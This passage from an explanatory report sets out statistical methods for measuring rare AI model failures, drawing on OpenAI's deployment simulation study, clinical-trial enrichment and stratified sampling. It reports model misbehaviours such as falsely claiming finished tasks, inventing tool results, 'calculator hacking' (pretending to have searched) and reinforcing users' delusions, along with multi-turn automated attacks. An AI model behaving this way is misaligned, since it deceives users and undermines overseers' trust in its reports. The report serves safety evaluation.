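4. Fix the instructions for the judge, here a language model, and count how often each known misbehaviour occurs. That share is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same judge to real conversations with the new model and compare.

The last step shows when a forecast was wrong, which an ordinary test set doesn't do. Using real messages also makes the test hard for a model to detect.

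The study covers about 1.3 million conversations with four "Thinking" models of the GPT-5 series between August 2025 and March 2026. About 700,000 of them are with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 with each of the other three. Williams and colleagues tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour, including forbidden content, such as harassment or help with violence, and dishonesty, such as making up facts or falsely claiming to have finished a task. Most are rare. In GPT-5.4's real conversations, unsafe answers about self-harm occurred 3.7 times per 100,000 answers and made-up facts 322 times.

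Even this sample leaves out business customers, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and users who don't allow OpenAI to use their data to improve models. If people in trouble prefer temporary chats, for example, the sample contains too few of them.

Williams and colleagues also registered a prediction that GPT-5.4's real conversations would contain no new kind of misbehaviour at a rate of about 0.003% or more, or roughly one answer in 35,000. They set this threshold with reasoning similar to the rule of three, but stricter. They assumed that their search would find any new behaviour appearing at least ten times in 700,000 conversations, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds. To keep the chance of missing any of them below 5%, they needed each kind to have at most a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. That requires an average of 20 appearances in 700,000 conversations,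 which is a rate of 0.00286%.

The search found nothing new, as predicted. But at ten million answers a day, a behaviour just below the threshold would occur more than 280 times daily. The result also depends on the assumption that ten appearances are enough for the search to detect a behaviour. The evidence is one earlier behaviour, "calculator hacking", in which GPT-5.1 used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The search for new behaviours would have caught it before release, but it was fairly common, and Williams and colleagues call this limited evidence.

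### How good were the forecasts?

Williams and colleagues compared deployment simulation with Challenging Prompts, a set of real messages that had led earlier models to misbehave and that OpenAI reports results on when it releases a model. They used each method to predict whether each of nine kinds of forbidden content would become more or less common with each of three releases, making 27 predictions per method. In 13 of these cases, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment simulation got the direction right in 12 of the 13 (92%), and Challenging Prompts in 7 (54%). The gap was smaller over all 27 cases, where deployment simulation was right in 20 and Challenging Prompts in 16.

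This advantage is real, but the percentages exaggerate it. Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts concern extremist content. No model had produced any on the test prompts, so the prompts gave no direction, and this was counted as a miss. Without those three cases, the score is 9 out of 10 against 7 out of 10 for Challenging Prompts. The 13 cases are also not independent, because they come from only three releases, and a release that makes one kind of content more common may do the same for others.

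Forecasting that a new model will misbehave exactly as often as the last one takes much less work than deployment simulation and did just as well overall. For GPT-5.4, deployment simulation beat this forecast in 11 of 20 categories but not on average (p = 0.66), so the study did not support the prediction that simulation would be more accurate. In nine of the categories, the rate had changed by a factor of less than 1.5 between the two models, which makes "no change" hard to beat, and the simulation was more accurate in only three of them. It was more accurate in eight of the 11 where the rate changed more. Developers most need to know about those 11 categories, but nobody can tell before release which ones they will be.

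The simulation improved most on the no-change forecast when predicting how often the model would lie about tools, for example by inventing a search result. The previous model did this 65 times per 100,000 answers. The simulation predicted 198 for GPT-5.4, and the real figure was 207, a threefold increase that the no-change forecast would have missed. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5.

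The worst forecast was off by a factor of 21. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 answers, and the real figure was 35.2. The previous model's rate was 11, so the simulation predicted a large fall in a behaviour that tripled. Sampling error can't explain this. If the forecast used the roughly 200,000 conversations available from the previous model, 1.7 per 100,000 means three or four cases, and the 95% upper bound would be below 5 per 100,000. The real rate was more than seven times that bound. An upper bound accounts only for sampling error, not for other differences between the test and real use.

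To find the cause, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 answer messages from its own real conversations. This kept what users asked the same, so any remaining error had to come from the simulation. Most of the largest errors remained. If the simulation had reproduced real conditions perfectly, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. The researchers suspect the main cause was software that generated answers slightly differently from the real product, a difference they have since corrected.

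The study's history is another reason for some caution. The team registered its first forecasts before GPT-5.4's release, then improved the simulation and registered new ones six weeks later, before anyone had looked at the real results. After looking, it found two mistakes in the figures for the rival methods, and correcting them made both methods look better. Deployment simulation still gave better estimates than Challenging Prompts in six of nine categories (p = 0.047), but Williams and colleagues no longer present this as a confirmed prediction. They published every version, which makes the remaining results easier to believe.

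Agent sessions are harder to replay because they depend on files and websites that have since changed. Running an untested model on live systems would also risk causing the harm the test is meant to predict. OpenAI instead had a second language model imitate the tools' responses in about 120,000 coding sessions by its own employees. When another model had to pick the real session from a pair, it at first chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. That figure rose to 49.5%, close to chance, once the imitating model had access to the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a record of past tool responses and read-only versions of online services.

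### Without access to private conversations

Only the developer has recent conversations with its own product. Outside researchers can use WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024 whose users got free access to older OpenAI models in return for letting researchers publish their conversations. Williams and colleagues had three GPT-5 models rewrite the last answer in 100,000 of these chats. The resulting forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. Using the WildChat forecasts to pick the better of two models gave the right answer 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

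That is surprisingly good for chats two or three years old. But it may overstate how well the method works, since both the old and new chats come from users of OpenAI's models. Nobody has yet shown that WildChat predicts the behaviour of another company's model as well. Outsiders also usually can't read a model's private reasoning, which the judge used to detect dishonesty. Without it, the average error for the dishonesty categories was 3.1-fold instead of 2.5-fold, a difference that could be due to chance.

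For rare failures, the size of the collection is a more basic problem. At GPT-5.4's real rate of unsafe answers about self-harm, 100,000 chats would contain fewer than four such answers.

### Failures too rare for a million conversations

OpenAI says its method can't be expected to measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages. At ten million messages a day, a behaviour at that limit occurs 50 times daily. The limit is an average over all users, and the method is much less sensitive within a small subset of messages. For example, OpenAI earlier estimated that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. A random sample of 700,000 messages would contain about 70 of these, and even if the model handled them all well, the upper bound on its failure rate on such messages would be about 4%.

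Williams and colleagues give a more extreme example, a catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations. A simulation of one million conversations has a 90% chance of missing it, and a 95% chance of seeing it at least once would take 30 million. As a next step, they suggest stratified sampling, which here means drawing more of the conversations in which misbehaviour is likely and then correcting for the bias. They add that even this may fail if the new model can do things the old one couldn't, because nobody will have asked the old model to do them.

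## What can clinical trials teach about choosing test cases?

Medical researchers have long studied events that are rare in a random group of patients. They usually use *enrichment*, which means recruiting people in whom a drug's effect, if it has one, will be easier to detect. The US Food and Drug Administration accepts the practice, and its *Enrichment Strategies for Clinical Trials* (2019) describes three strategies. Researchers can recruit patients whose results vary less for reasons unrelated to the drug, patients more likely to have the event it should prevent, or patients more likely to respond to it. In AI testing, a new model or safeguard takes the place of the drug, and test inputs take the place of the patients.

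### Reducing variability

If some patients in a trial never take their pills, the drug will look weaker than it is. The Physicians' Health Study, whose patients were all doctors, first gave everyone a placebo for 18 weeks and asked whether they took it as instructed. About a third reported poor adherence, and the researchers left them out of the trial. Adherence among the rest was 90% over five years. If the excluded third had joined and never taken the drug, the drug's average effect would have shrunk by a third, and the trial would have needed more than twice as many people to detect it.

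AI evaluators can reduce variability by keeping a model's settings constant, giving both models the same prompts, and dropping prompts so ambiguous that judges can't agree on what a good answer is. They have to do this before they see the results. The FDA doesn't allow researchers to drop patients who don't reliably take their treatment after assigning them to it, because they are not a random sample. Even patients who reliably take a placebo have different outcomes from those who take it less reliably.

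Screening can also hide harm. Two large trials of the heart drug carvedilol first gave it to all the candidates, then excluded those who couldn't tolerate it, including some who died. This made the drug look better tolerated than it would be among new patients. An AI evaluator who discards conversations that crashed or broke off early could similarly make a system look safer than it is.

### Choosing cases at higher risk

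*Prognostic enrichment* means recruiting patients who are more likely to have the event of interest. The CONSENSUS trial tested the drug enalapril on people with very severe heart failure. In the placebo group, 44% died within six months. Enalapril cut deaths by 40%, and the researchers needed only 253 patients to show this. Later trials in people who were less ill needed 2,000 to 4,000 patients and had to count events other than death, too, because too few people died early.

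A short calculation explains the difference. Suppose a drug halves deaths, from 10% to 5% in a high-risk group or from 1% to 0.5% in a low-risk group. For an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level, the number of patients needed in each arm of the trial is roughly:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the death rates without and with the drug, and 7.85 follows from the chosen significance level and 80% power. The high-risk trial needs about 430 patients per arm and the low-risk trial about 4,700. In each trial, around 45 people in the untreated arm would die. A trial's power depends mainly on how many events occur during it, and events accumulate faster among high-risk patients.

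The reduction in sample size is much larger for the patchy model described at the start, which fails half the time on 0.1% of conversations and never elsewhere. Suppose a safeguard halves the model's failure rate. An evaluator who samples only from that 0.1% needs about 55 conversations with each version to detect the improvement. Sampling at random from all traffic takes about 94,000 with each, because the overall failure rate falls only from 0.05% to 0.025%.

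An enriched test can measure the failure rate in a slice of conversations, or the difference between two models there. But it can't give the failure rate over all conversations unless the evaluator also knows what share of conversations fall in the slice and how often the model fails outside it. Even the slice's rate will be wrong if the evaluator picked the hardest cases in the slice instead of a random sample.

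In the enalapril trials, the drug prevented a larger share of deaths in the sickest patients than in the others, so the relative effect in CONSENSUS would have been too optimistic for most people with heart failure. Researchers often hope that the relative effect will carry over, so that a drug that halves deaths among the very sick will also halve them among the mildly ill, but these results are a reason not to rely on that.

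### Choosing cases where a safeguard should help

*Predictive enrichment* means recruiting patients who are more likely to respond to the treatment. The cancer drug vemurafenib targets a mutation found in 40% to 60% of melanomas. In an early study, tumours responded in 11 of 16 patients with the mutation and in none of five without it. The main trial therefore enrolled only patients with the mutation, 675 in total. It stopped early after vemurafenib cut the risk of death by 63% compared with an older drug.

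Including patients who can't respond to a treatment dilutes its average effect. If only a quarter of patients benefit, the average benefit is a quarter of what it would be among those patients alone. The necessary sample grows with the square of the dilution, so an unselected trial needs 16 times as many patients as a trial that enrolls only those who benefit. If the other three quarters get half the benefit, the unselected trial needs 2.6 times as many.

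A particular safeguard may help in only some high-risk cases. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes tests of safety summaries, short notes that carry warning signs from one conversation to later ones. These notes can't help much when a user's first message openly asks for a way to die, however often the model mishandles such messages. OpenAI therefore tested scenarios in which the risk became clear only over time. The summaries improved GPT-5.5 Instant's safe-response performance by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases involving harm to others.

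Suppose a model fails on 20% of a set of hard prompts, and a safeguard halves that rate on a quarter of them but does nothing for the rest. To detect the effect, an evaluator needs about 200 prompts per version if they all come from that quarter, and about 3,800 if they come from the whole set.

The measure of success matters as much as the choice of cases. After a heart attack, patients with frequent extra heartbeats have a much higher risk of sudden death, so doctors expected drugs that suppress those beats to save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial enrolled only patients in whom the drugs had cut extra beats by at least 70%. The drugs more than doubled mortality. The FDA does not blame the enrichment, which made the result easier to interpret because nobody could argue that the drugs had failed to suppress the beats. A safeguard meant to remove alarming words from a chatbot's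 answers could likewise remove all of them and still leave users worse off.

### Narrowing the population partway through

Researchers often don't know in advance which patients will respond to a treatment. In *adaptive enrichment*, they look at the data partway through a trial and may then recruit only from the group that seems to benefit. They have to write the rule for this decision beforehand. A draft international guideline makes such planning part of the definition of an adaptive trial (Eglovitch, 2025, *ICH releases E20 guideline to assist sponsors in designing adaptive clinical trials*).

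PANDA's *Adaptive Population Enrichment (APE)*, part of an online guide to trial design, describes how this worked in the TAPPAS trial. Researchers tested whether adding an experimental drug to a standard one would slow angiosarcoma, a cancer of the blood vessels. They expected half the patients to have skin tumours, and earlier evidence suggested that the drug might work better for those patients. After about 120 patients, the researchers would calculate the chance that the trial would succeed. If the chance was below 30% for all patients but at least 50% for those with skin tumours, they would recruit another 160 patients, all with skin tumours. If it was between 30% and 95% for all patients, they would recruit 220 more of both types. Otherwise they would recruit 70 more.

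Testing two populations gives a useless drug two chances to succeed by luck. To guard against this, the TAPPAS researchers would have claimed a benefit for patients with skin tumours only if the drug passed two tests, each with a 2.5% chance of a false positive. One tested for an effect in those patients alone, and the other tested the hypothesis that the drug had no effect in either population. They never used the option to narrow recruitment. The chance of success was below 5% for both populations, patients on the new combination seemed to be doing worse, and the monitoring committee recommended stopping the trial.

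Choosing a group because its results look striking also exaggerates the estimated effect in that group. Thall (2021), in *Adaptive Enrichment Designs in Clinical Trials*, illustrates this with ten random numbers between 0 and 1. Each number is 0.5 on average, but the largest of the ten is 0.91 on average.

Safety testers who search for a model's worst slice face the same bias. Suppose a model fails on 5% of prompts in each of 20 slices, and a tester tries 100 prompts per slice. The worst-looking slice will show a failure rate of about 9% on average, though it is no worse than the others. Testers can correct for this by measuring the chosen slice again on fresh prompts. Retesting is easier for AI evaluators than for doctors, who may have to wait years for new patients.

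Another remedy is to study a mix of groups in the second stage instead of only one. *A Unified Adaptive Enrichment Design for Power Enhancement* (Shao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) proposes choosing the mix by weighing statistical power against a penalty for moving away from the groups' original shares. In simulations, this gave more power and much less exaggeration than conventional enrichment. The result is an average over the chosen mix, so researchers have to report the mix. An AI evaluator who kept testing every slice in this way would be less likely to drop a dangerous one that happened to look safe early on.

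### OpenAI's mental health test

OpenAI's October 2025 evaluation of sensitive conversations used prognostic enrichment. Because few messages show signs of psychosis or mania, the company tested its models on conversations chosen for their difficulty. Compliance with its guidelines rose from 27% for the August version of GPT-5 to 92% for the October version.

Part of that gain comes from how OpenAI chose the cases. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the company built the test around cases that its existing models handled badly. An old model and a new one could be equally safe, each failing independently on 10% of prompts. If an evaluator tests both only on prompts that the old model always fails, the old model will score 0% and the new one 90%.

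OpenAI's estimates from real use give some idea of the size of this effect. The middle column below follows from the test scores, and the last is the company's estimate for actual conversations:

| Type of conversation | Compliance in the test, August to October | Fall in undesired answers in the test | Estimated fall in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 27% to 92% | about 90% | 65% |
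| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 50% to 97% | about 94% | 80% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 77% to 91% | about 61% | 65% |

The large improvement in real use is good evidence that the new model is better. But the test exaggerated the improvement in the first two categories, for which OpenAI had just built new tests around its models' failures. Selection would produce this pattern, though three categories are too few to be sure, and real conversations differ from the test in other ways. Mental health experts compared the October model with the older GPT-4o and found 39% to 52% fewer undesired answers, but that comparison used a different baseline and different judges, so it doesn't show whether selection was the cause.

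A drug trial with similar selection suggests a better design. Blood pressure drugs called ACE inhibitors make some people cough. Researchers found 84 elderly patients with this problem, confirmed it by giving them the ACE inhibitor lisinopril, and then randomly assigned them to one of three drugs. On lisinopril, 97% coughed again. On the newer drug losartan, 18% did, and on metolazone, which doesn't cause coughing, 21% did. The metolazone group showed how many of these patients would cough anyway. An AI evaluator could also test an unrelated model whose failures played no part in choosing the cases. If that model also did far better than the old model, much of the new model's apparent gain would come from selection.

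The researchers had to give lisinopril again because side effects don't always return. A drug that failed once may also work the second time. In a trial of the blood pressure drug captopril, about a quarter of the patients who had not responded to standard treatment responded when they received it again. Language models are also inconsistent, so OpenAI also ran the August model on the finished test.

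The FDA warns that if a new drug beats an old one in patients who did not respond to the old one, this doesn't show that the new drug is better for patients in general. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) still includes a similar warning about error rates on the company's hard tests. It adds that two earlier models score lower on one set of attacks partly because OpenAI designed those attacks to break earlier models. The deployment simulation study found that hard prompts of this kind were also poor at predicting whether a type of failure would become more or less common.

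OpenAI published an estimated 65% fall in undesired answers in real use, but it didn't publish either model's rate, which matters most to users. If the August model gave undesired answers in 10% of these conversations, the October model does so in 3.5%. If the August rate was 40%, the October rate is 14%.

Finding the right conversations in real traffic is difficult too. OpenAI compares it to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Suppose a detector catches 99% of messages with signs of psychosis or mania and wrongly flags 1% of all others. If 100 messages in a million are real cases, it would flag 99 of them along with about 10,000 ordinary messages. Unless someone removes those ordinary messages, they will mostly determine any failure rate measured on the flagged set.

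The FDA also expects researchers to describe in full how they selected participants, including how many candidates they turned away. AI developers usually disclose far less. In November 2025 the programmer Simon Willison complained that OpenAI gave almost no detail about what these benchmarks test beyond category names such as "mental health".

### Cases outside the enriched group

Whenever researchers enrich a trial, the FDA asks how much data they need on patients outside the enriched group. The answer depends on how likely doctors are to give those patients the drug, how many of them there are, and how much it could harm them. If only 10% of patients have the trait that predicts a response, the benefit to them could be smaller than the harm to the other 90%. If a strong biological reason rules out a response in the others, researchers may need no data on them. *Enrichment Strategies for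 Clinical Trials* (Temple, 2013), a presentation by a senior FDA official, advises that the enriched study should usually not be the only one.

AI developers need such data more than drug companies do. A doctor can test for a mutation and give vemurafenib only to patients who have it, but a change to a chatbot usually affects everyone who uses it. A safeguard that halves the patchy model's failures would prevent 2,500 a day in ten million conversations. If it also spoiled one in 1,000 ordinary conversations, perhaps by refusing a harmless question about medication, it would spoil about 10,000 a day. By the rule of three, an evaluator would need about 3,000 ordinary conversations with none spoiled to rule out damage on that scale.

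OpenAI's comparison of ordinary chats with and without safety summaries was a reasonable check for general annoyance, but it could easily miss a serious problem in one chat in 10,000. Many conversations also fall between ordinary chats and emergencies. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) acknowledges that most evaluations have concentrated on emergencies, leaving a gap in knowledge about the full range of mental health conversations. OpenAI built the benchmark with more than 80 licensed experts to help fill that gap.

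### Harms that trials miss

A trial of 3,000 patients will probably miss a side effect that occurs in one in 10,000, and enrichment helps only if researchers know who is at risk. Medicine therefore relies on *post-marketing surveillance*, the monitoring of a drug after it goes on sale. Doctors and patients report suspected side effects, and regulators can require further studies. The reports reveal new problems but rarely show how common they are, because many cases go unreported and nobody knows exactly how many people took the drug.

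Once researchers have some cases, they can use *case-control sampling* to look for the cause. They gather people who suffered the harm and comparable people who did not, and check how often each group had some earlier exposure or trait. Both groups are needed to tell whether a trait is linked to the harm. Dolan (2026), in *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real*, reports that 61% of the cases of "AI psychosis" at one medical centre were patients in their first episode of psychosis. These patients may be at special risk, or the centre may see many of them. If they also made up 61% of comparable patients without AI psychosis, there would be no sign of extra risk. If they made up only 20%, their odds of AI psychosis would be about six times those of other patients.

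The same method works on a chatbot's logs. Suppose a system fails in 5,000 of ten million conversations, and a developer wants to know whether long conversations are riskier. It draws 200 failures and 200 successes at random:

| | Long conversations | Short conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 80 | 120 |
| Successes | 20 | 180 |

The *odds ratio* is (80 × 180) / (120 × 20) = 6, so the odds of failure are six times as high in long conversations. The developer included a far larger share of the failures than of the successes, but this doesn't affect the ratio, because doubling the number of sampled failures would double both 80 and 120. When failures are rare in every group, the odds ratio is close to the ratio of the failure rates.

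The table doesn't reveal how often long conversations fail. Of the 100 in the sample, 80 failed, but only because the developer chose to make half the sample failures. To recover the real rate, the developer needs the *sampling fractions*, the shares of all failures and all successes that it drew. Here it drew one in 25 failures and about one in 50,000 successes. The 80 long failures therefore stand for 2,000 and the 20 long successes for about a million, which gives a failure rate of 0.2%. (The same kind of reweighting works for any sample that deliberately includes too many risky cases.)

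A developer has an advantage over drug regulators because it knows how many conversations its system handled. But it doesn't know how many failed unless it checks a random sample or has a detector with a known miss rate. If it relies on complaints, even the odds ratio may be wrong. Users who have spent hours in a conversation may be more likely to report a bad answer, which would make long conversations look riskier than they are.

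### Where the comparison with medicine breaks down

Researchers can give the same prompt to two models, or to one model 10,000 times, without one trial affecting the next, whereas a patient cannot take a drug and a placebo under identical conditions. The research group Transluce took advantage of this in August 2026. It built 157 simulated users, many of them difficult cases, and tested 77 versions of models from several companies in more than 50,000 conversations. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2–36% of conversations, compared with 69–82% for GPT-4o and two other models of its generation. Testing with simulated users also avoids putting real people in crisis at risk. However, the rates depend on how the simulated users behave and which ones the researchers included.

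Drugs stay the same for decades, so the enalapril results from 1987 still apply to enalapril. AI models are often replaced sooner, so long surveillance studies like those used in medicine would often end after the model had been replaced. OpenAI published its mental health evaluation on October 27, 2025, and by mid-November it was reporting test results for a successor, GPT-5.1. By the time Transluce tested GPT-4o, OpenAI no longer offered it in the ChatGPT app, so Transluce had to use the version for software developers, which may behave differently.

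Test cases also become outdated, because prompts that often made last year's model fail may seldom make this year's fail. If the evaluator only wants to know whether a new model is better, outdated prompts waste effort but rarely mislead. They are more dangerous when a developer wants to show that a new model is at least as safe as the old one. The FDA warns about this problem in drug trials designed to show that a new treatment is no worse than an existing one. If the patients were never likely to have the event being measured, even an inferior drug can pass. Similarly, two models that both score 99% on old prompts may differ greatly on new ones.

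Attackers are the hardest part of AI testing to compare with medicine. People who want harmful help from a model look for the requests that work, whereas patients don't get a disease because a drug would fail in them. A type of request can therefore become a larger share of use because the model fails on it. If an evaluator finds a rare phrasing that works and gives it a small weight, that weight will be far too low once the phrasing spreads online.

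Attackers can also try again and change their approach. In OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra, automated attackers read the model's answers and adjusted their strategy over several turns. For an attacker with n attempts, OpenAI counted the model as successful only if it gave no unsafe help in any of them.

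## How can risky inputs be oversampled without losing the true rate?

Since the 1930s, survey statisticians have oversampled some groups while still estimating the overall rate. They take a separate random sample from each group, or stratum, and average the results, weighting each by that group's share of the population.

### Stratified sampling

Suppose a developer has logs of ten million conversations but can grade only 10,000 of them. It runs a classifier over all the logs, which flags 1% as risky. Of the flagged conversations, 2% are failures, compared with one in 100,000 of the others. The overall failure rate is 0.01 × 0.02 + 0.99 × 0.00001, or about 0.021%. The developer knows how many conversations the classifier flagged, but it has to estimate the failure rate in each group by grading.

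The stratified estimate is the weighted sum from the start of this report, with measured failure rates (marked with a hat) in place of the true ones:

p̂ = W₁p̂₁ + W₂p̂₂

If the evaluator grades n₁ flagged and n₂ unflagged conversations, the variance of this estimate is:

W₁²S₁²/n₁ + W₂²S₂²/n₂

Here S is the standard deviation within a stratum, which equals √(p(1 − p)) when each case either passes or fails. The square root of the estimate's variance is the standard error, a typical distance between the estimate and the true rate.

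Each extra case in a stratum reduces that stratum's part of the variance, but by less each time. According to *TS-Neyman* (2026), a paper on testing models with a limited grading budget, going from n cases to n + 1 reduces it in proportion to W²S²/(n(n + 1)), where W is the stratum's share and S is its standard deviation. An evaluator who always grades the next case where the reduction is largest will end up with WS/n equal in every stratum, so the best sample size for a stratum is proportional to WS. Statisticians call this *Neyman allocation*, after Jerzy Neyman, who published it in 1934.

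In the example, W × S is 0.0014 for flagged conversations and 0.0031 for the rest, so about 31% of the grading should go to the flagged ones. The table compares this with other ways to split 10,000 cases:

| Design | Flagged cases | Unflagged cases | Failures expected | Standard error as a share of the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | about 100 | about 9,900 | 2 | 69% |
| Neyman allocation | 3,090 | 6,910 | 62 | 22% |
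| Half and half | 5,000 | 5,000 | 100 | 23% |
| Mostly flagged | 9,000 | 1,000 | 180 | 48% |

Neyman allocation cuts the variance to about a tenth. A random sample would need about 102,000 cases to match it. The half-and-half split does almost as well, so an evaluator doesn't need to get the allocation exactly right. The last design finds the most failures but is much less precise, because only 1,000 cases represent 99% of the traffic.

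When failures are rare, S is almost exactly √p, so the best sampling rate grows with the square root of the failure rate. Flagged conversations fail 2,000 times as often as the others, but the evaluator should sample them only about 44 times as densely. Kalton and Anderson (1986), in *Sampling Rare Populations*, a review of survey methods, also divide each stratum's allocation by the square root of the cost per case. If flagged conversations take four times as long to grade, the evaluator should sample them half as densely relative to the others, or about 22 times as densely.

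### Failures outside the flagged group

With Neyman allocation, the evaluator expects only 0.07 failures among the 6,910 unflagged conversations, so there is a 93% chance of finding none. If none are found, the estimate will be about 0.020%, close to the true rate. But the usual formula will use zero as the unflagged failure rate, so the standard error will be 44% too small.

*Estimating the prevalence of rare events* (Liu, 2019) describes the same problem at YouTube. In a simulated example with 1,000 videos, the standard error was 40% too small on average when the low-risk group contained no violations. Oversampling risky inputs makes this worse because it leaves fewer cases from the low-risk group, where failures are already hardest to find. Liu recommends a stratified Wilson interval, which in effect adds a few imaginary passes and failures to each stratum. In simulations resembling YouTube's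 problem, ordinary confidence intervals performed poorly until the sample reached about 100,000 videos.

If the evaluator finds one unflagged failure, the estimate rises from 0.020% to 0.034%, because each sampled unflagged conversation represents 44 times as many conversations as a flagged one.

By the rule of three, 6,910 clean cases give an upper bound of 0.043% for the failure rate among unflagged conversations, which is already twice the true overall rate. Adding the flagged group's contribution of 0.020% brings the total to about 0.063%. A random sample of 10,000 conversations with two failures, the most likely number, would give the same upper bound. So Neyman allocation makes the estimate much more precise but doesn't lower the upper bound. To lower it, the evaluator has to grade more unflagged conversations. If they graded 30,000 and all were clean, the unflagged group's part of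 the bound would fall to 0.01%.

Evaluators should never drop the low-risk stratum, however few failures it has had so far, because they can't know how many failures the classifier misses without grading some unflagged conversations. In this example, those conversations take up more than two thirds of the budget, and an evaluator who skipped them would miss just 5% of failures. But suppose a new kind of failure, which the classifier doesn't recognise, affects one in 2,000 unflagged conversations. The true failure rate rises to about 0.07%, but an evaluator who grades only flagged conversations will still report 0.02%. One who also grades 6,910 unflagged conversations has a 97% chance of finding at least one of the new failures.

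*Counting Under Disagreement* (2026), a study of how to divide reading between people and AI, explains that if reviewers read only the highest-ranked items, the rest have no chance of selection, so no estimate of their total can be unbiased without further assumptions. The paper mentions, but doesn't test, a practical alternative in which reviewers read all the most important items and a random sample of the rest.

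Survey researchers studying a minority sometimes leave out areas where few of its members live. Kalton and Anderson accept this if those areas contain a small enough share of the minority and the people left out resemble the rest. But they warn that the data used to choose the areas are usually out of date. A classifier trained on last year's failures is out of date in the same way.

Excluding uncertain cases can distort an estimated rate. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) looked for security vulnerabilities in "skills", packages of instructions and sometimes code that people give to AI agents. For its detailed analysis, it oversampled skills with rare kinds of vulnerability, then reweighted the results. Its headline figure, that 26.1% of skills were vulnerable, left out 1,203 skills that the classifier was uncertain about. When the researchers checked 50 of these by hand, 22 were vulnerable.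 If the same share of all the uncertain skills are vulnerable, the true rate is nearly 28%.

### Allocating cases before the failure rates are known

Neyman allocation depends on the failure rates the evaluator is trying to measure. The evaluator can guess these rates from an automatic judge's scores. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) tried this with 19 AI systems, giving more human grades to strata where the scores suggested more uncertainty. The mean squared error of the estimate fell for 13 systems, by as much as 49.5%, but rose by 71.7% in the worst case. The method does badly when it gives too few human grades to a stratum whose outcomes still vary a lot.

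A pilot sample makes this mistake less likely. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2024), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, first grade a fixed number of cases in every stratum, then use the results to decide how many more to grade in each. They also add one imaginary failure and one imaginary success to each stratum, so that a stratum with no failures in the pilot still gets more cases. They tested this on online comments that had passed a simple keyword filter, and 4.1% of those comments were toxic. The best designs reduced the grading needed by up to half. The reduction was far smaller than in the worked example because toxic comments were much more common and the classifier's scores separated them less cleanly. A bad classifier makes stratified sampling less efficient but doesn't bias the estimate, since people still grade the cases and the evaluator still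 knows the size of each stratum.

Scores are harder to get before a model's release, when there are no logged answers to classify. The evaluator can score users' messages instead. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) suggests another method, in which a substitute model answers each question ten times and the evaluator groups the questions by how much those answers differ in meaning. This could help find questions on which models are unsure, but questions that a model consistently gets wrong would look safe.

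### When oversampling gains little

Kalton and Anderson found that oversampling a stratum gives a large gain only if rare cases are much more common there than elsewhere and the stratum contains a large share of all rare cases. Suppose 5% of a population has a disease, and one group, also 5% of the population, contains half of the cases, so half its members have the disease. Oversampling this group reduces the variance by only 15%, because the other half of the cases are scattered among everyone else.

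For rare failures in two strata, the variance under Neyman allocation, divided by the variance of a random sample, is approximately:

(√(A₁W₁) + √(A₂W₂))²

A is the share of all failures that occur in a stratum, and W is its share of traffic. If a classifier flags 1% of traffic, the formula gives these results for a test with 10,000 cases:

| Share of all failures that the classifier flags | Variance compared with a random sample | Random cases needed for the same precision |
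|---|---|---|
| 20% | 87% | 11,000 |
| 50% | 60% | 17,000 |
| 80% | 29% | 35,000 |
| 95% | 10% | 98,000 |
| 99% | 4% | 250,000 |

Most of the gain from oversampling comes when the classifier catches the last few failures, so a developer whose classifier catches half of all failures may gain more by improving it than by paying for more grading. For the even model described at the start, which fails equally often on every input, the flagged 1% of traffic would contain only 1% of failures, and oversampling would not help. An evaluator who used the 3,090 and 6,910 split on that model anyway would get a variance 42% higher than from a random sample.

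### Methods for surveying rare populations

Survey researchers have other ways to study groups that are hard to find. Kalton (2009), in *Methods for oversampling rare subpopulations in social surveys*, notes that oversampling a group is fairly easy if the list used for sampling shows who belongs to it. It is harder when nobody can identify the members in advance. Similarly, conversations are easier to oversample by language, which logs usually record, than by whether the writer is suicidal, which they usually don't.

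The simplest approach is *screening*, in which researchers contact a large random sample, ask a few quick questions, and interview only the people who belong to the group. One British survey of disabled people screened 250,000 households by post. An AI developer can similarly run a classifier over a random sample of logs and grade only the conversations that belong to a slice. However, screening may miss people the researchers want to find. Telephone surveys, for example, found too few deaf people, and a search for the word "suicide" would miss users who describe their plans in other words.

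In *two-phase sampling*, researchers use a cheap, imperfect test to divide a large sample into likely and unlikely cases, then give an expensive test to a larger share of the likely ones. For example, in a survey of neurological disorders in a rural American county, researchers first asked households about symptoms and then had a neurologist examine the people who might be ill. Kalton and Anderson cite two rules of thumb from the statistician W. Edwards Deming. The expensive test should cost at least six times as much as the cheap one, and preferably 40 times or more, and the cheap test should catch at least about three quarters of the rare cases.

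Two-phase sampling suits agent runs particularly well. If an expert needs an hour to read a run and an automatic scan of its actions costs a few cents, reading costs far more than 40 times as much as scanning. The developer can also make the scan more sensitive, so that it flags more harmless runs but misses fewer harmful ones. A study of deafness in children did this by using a lower threshold for hearing loss in the first test than in the final one. Even so, a very small rate of missed cases can add up to a large number when the unflagged group is large.

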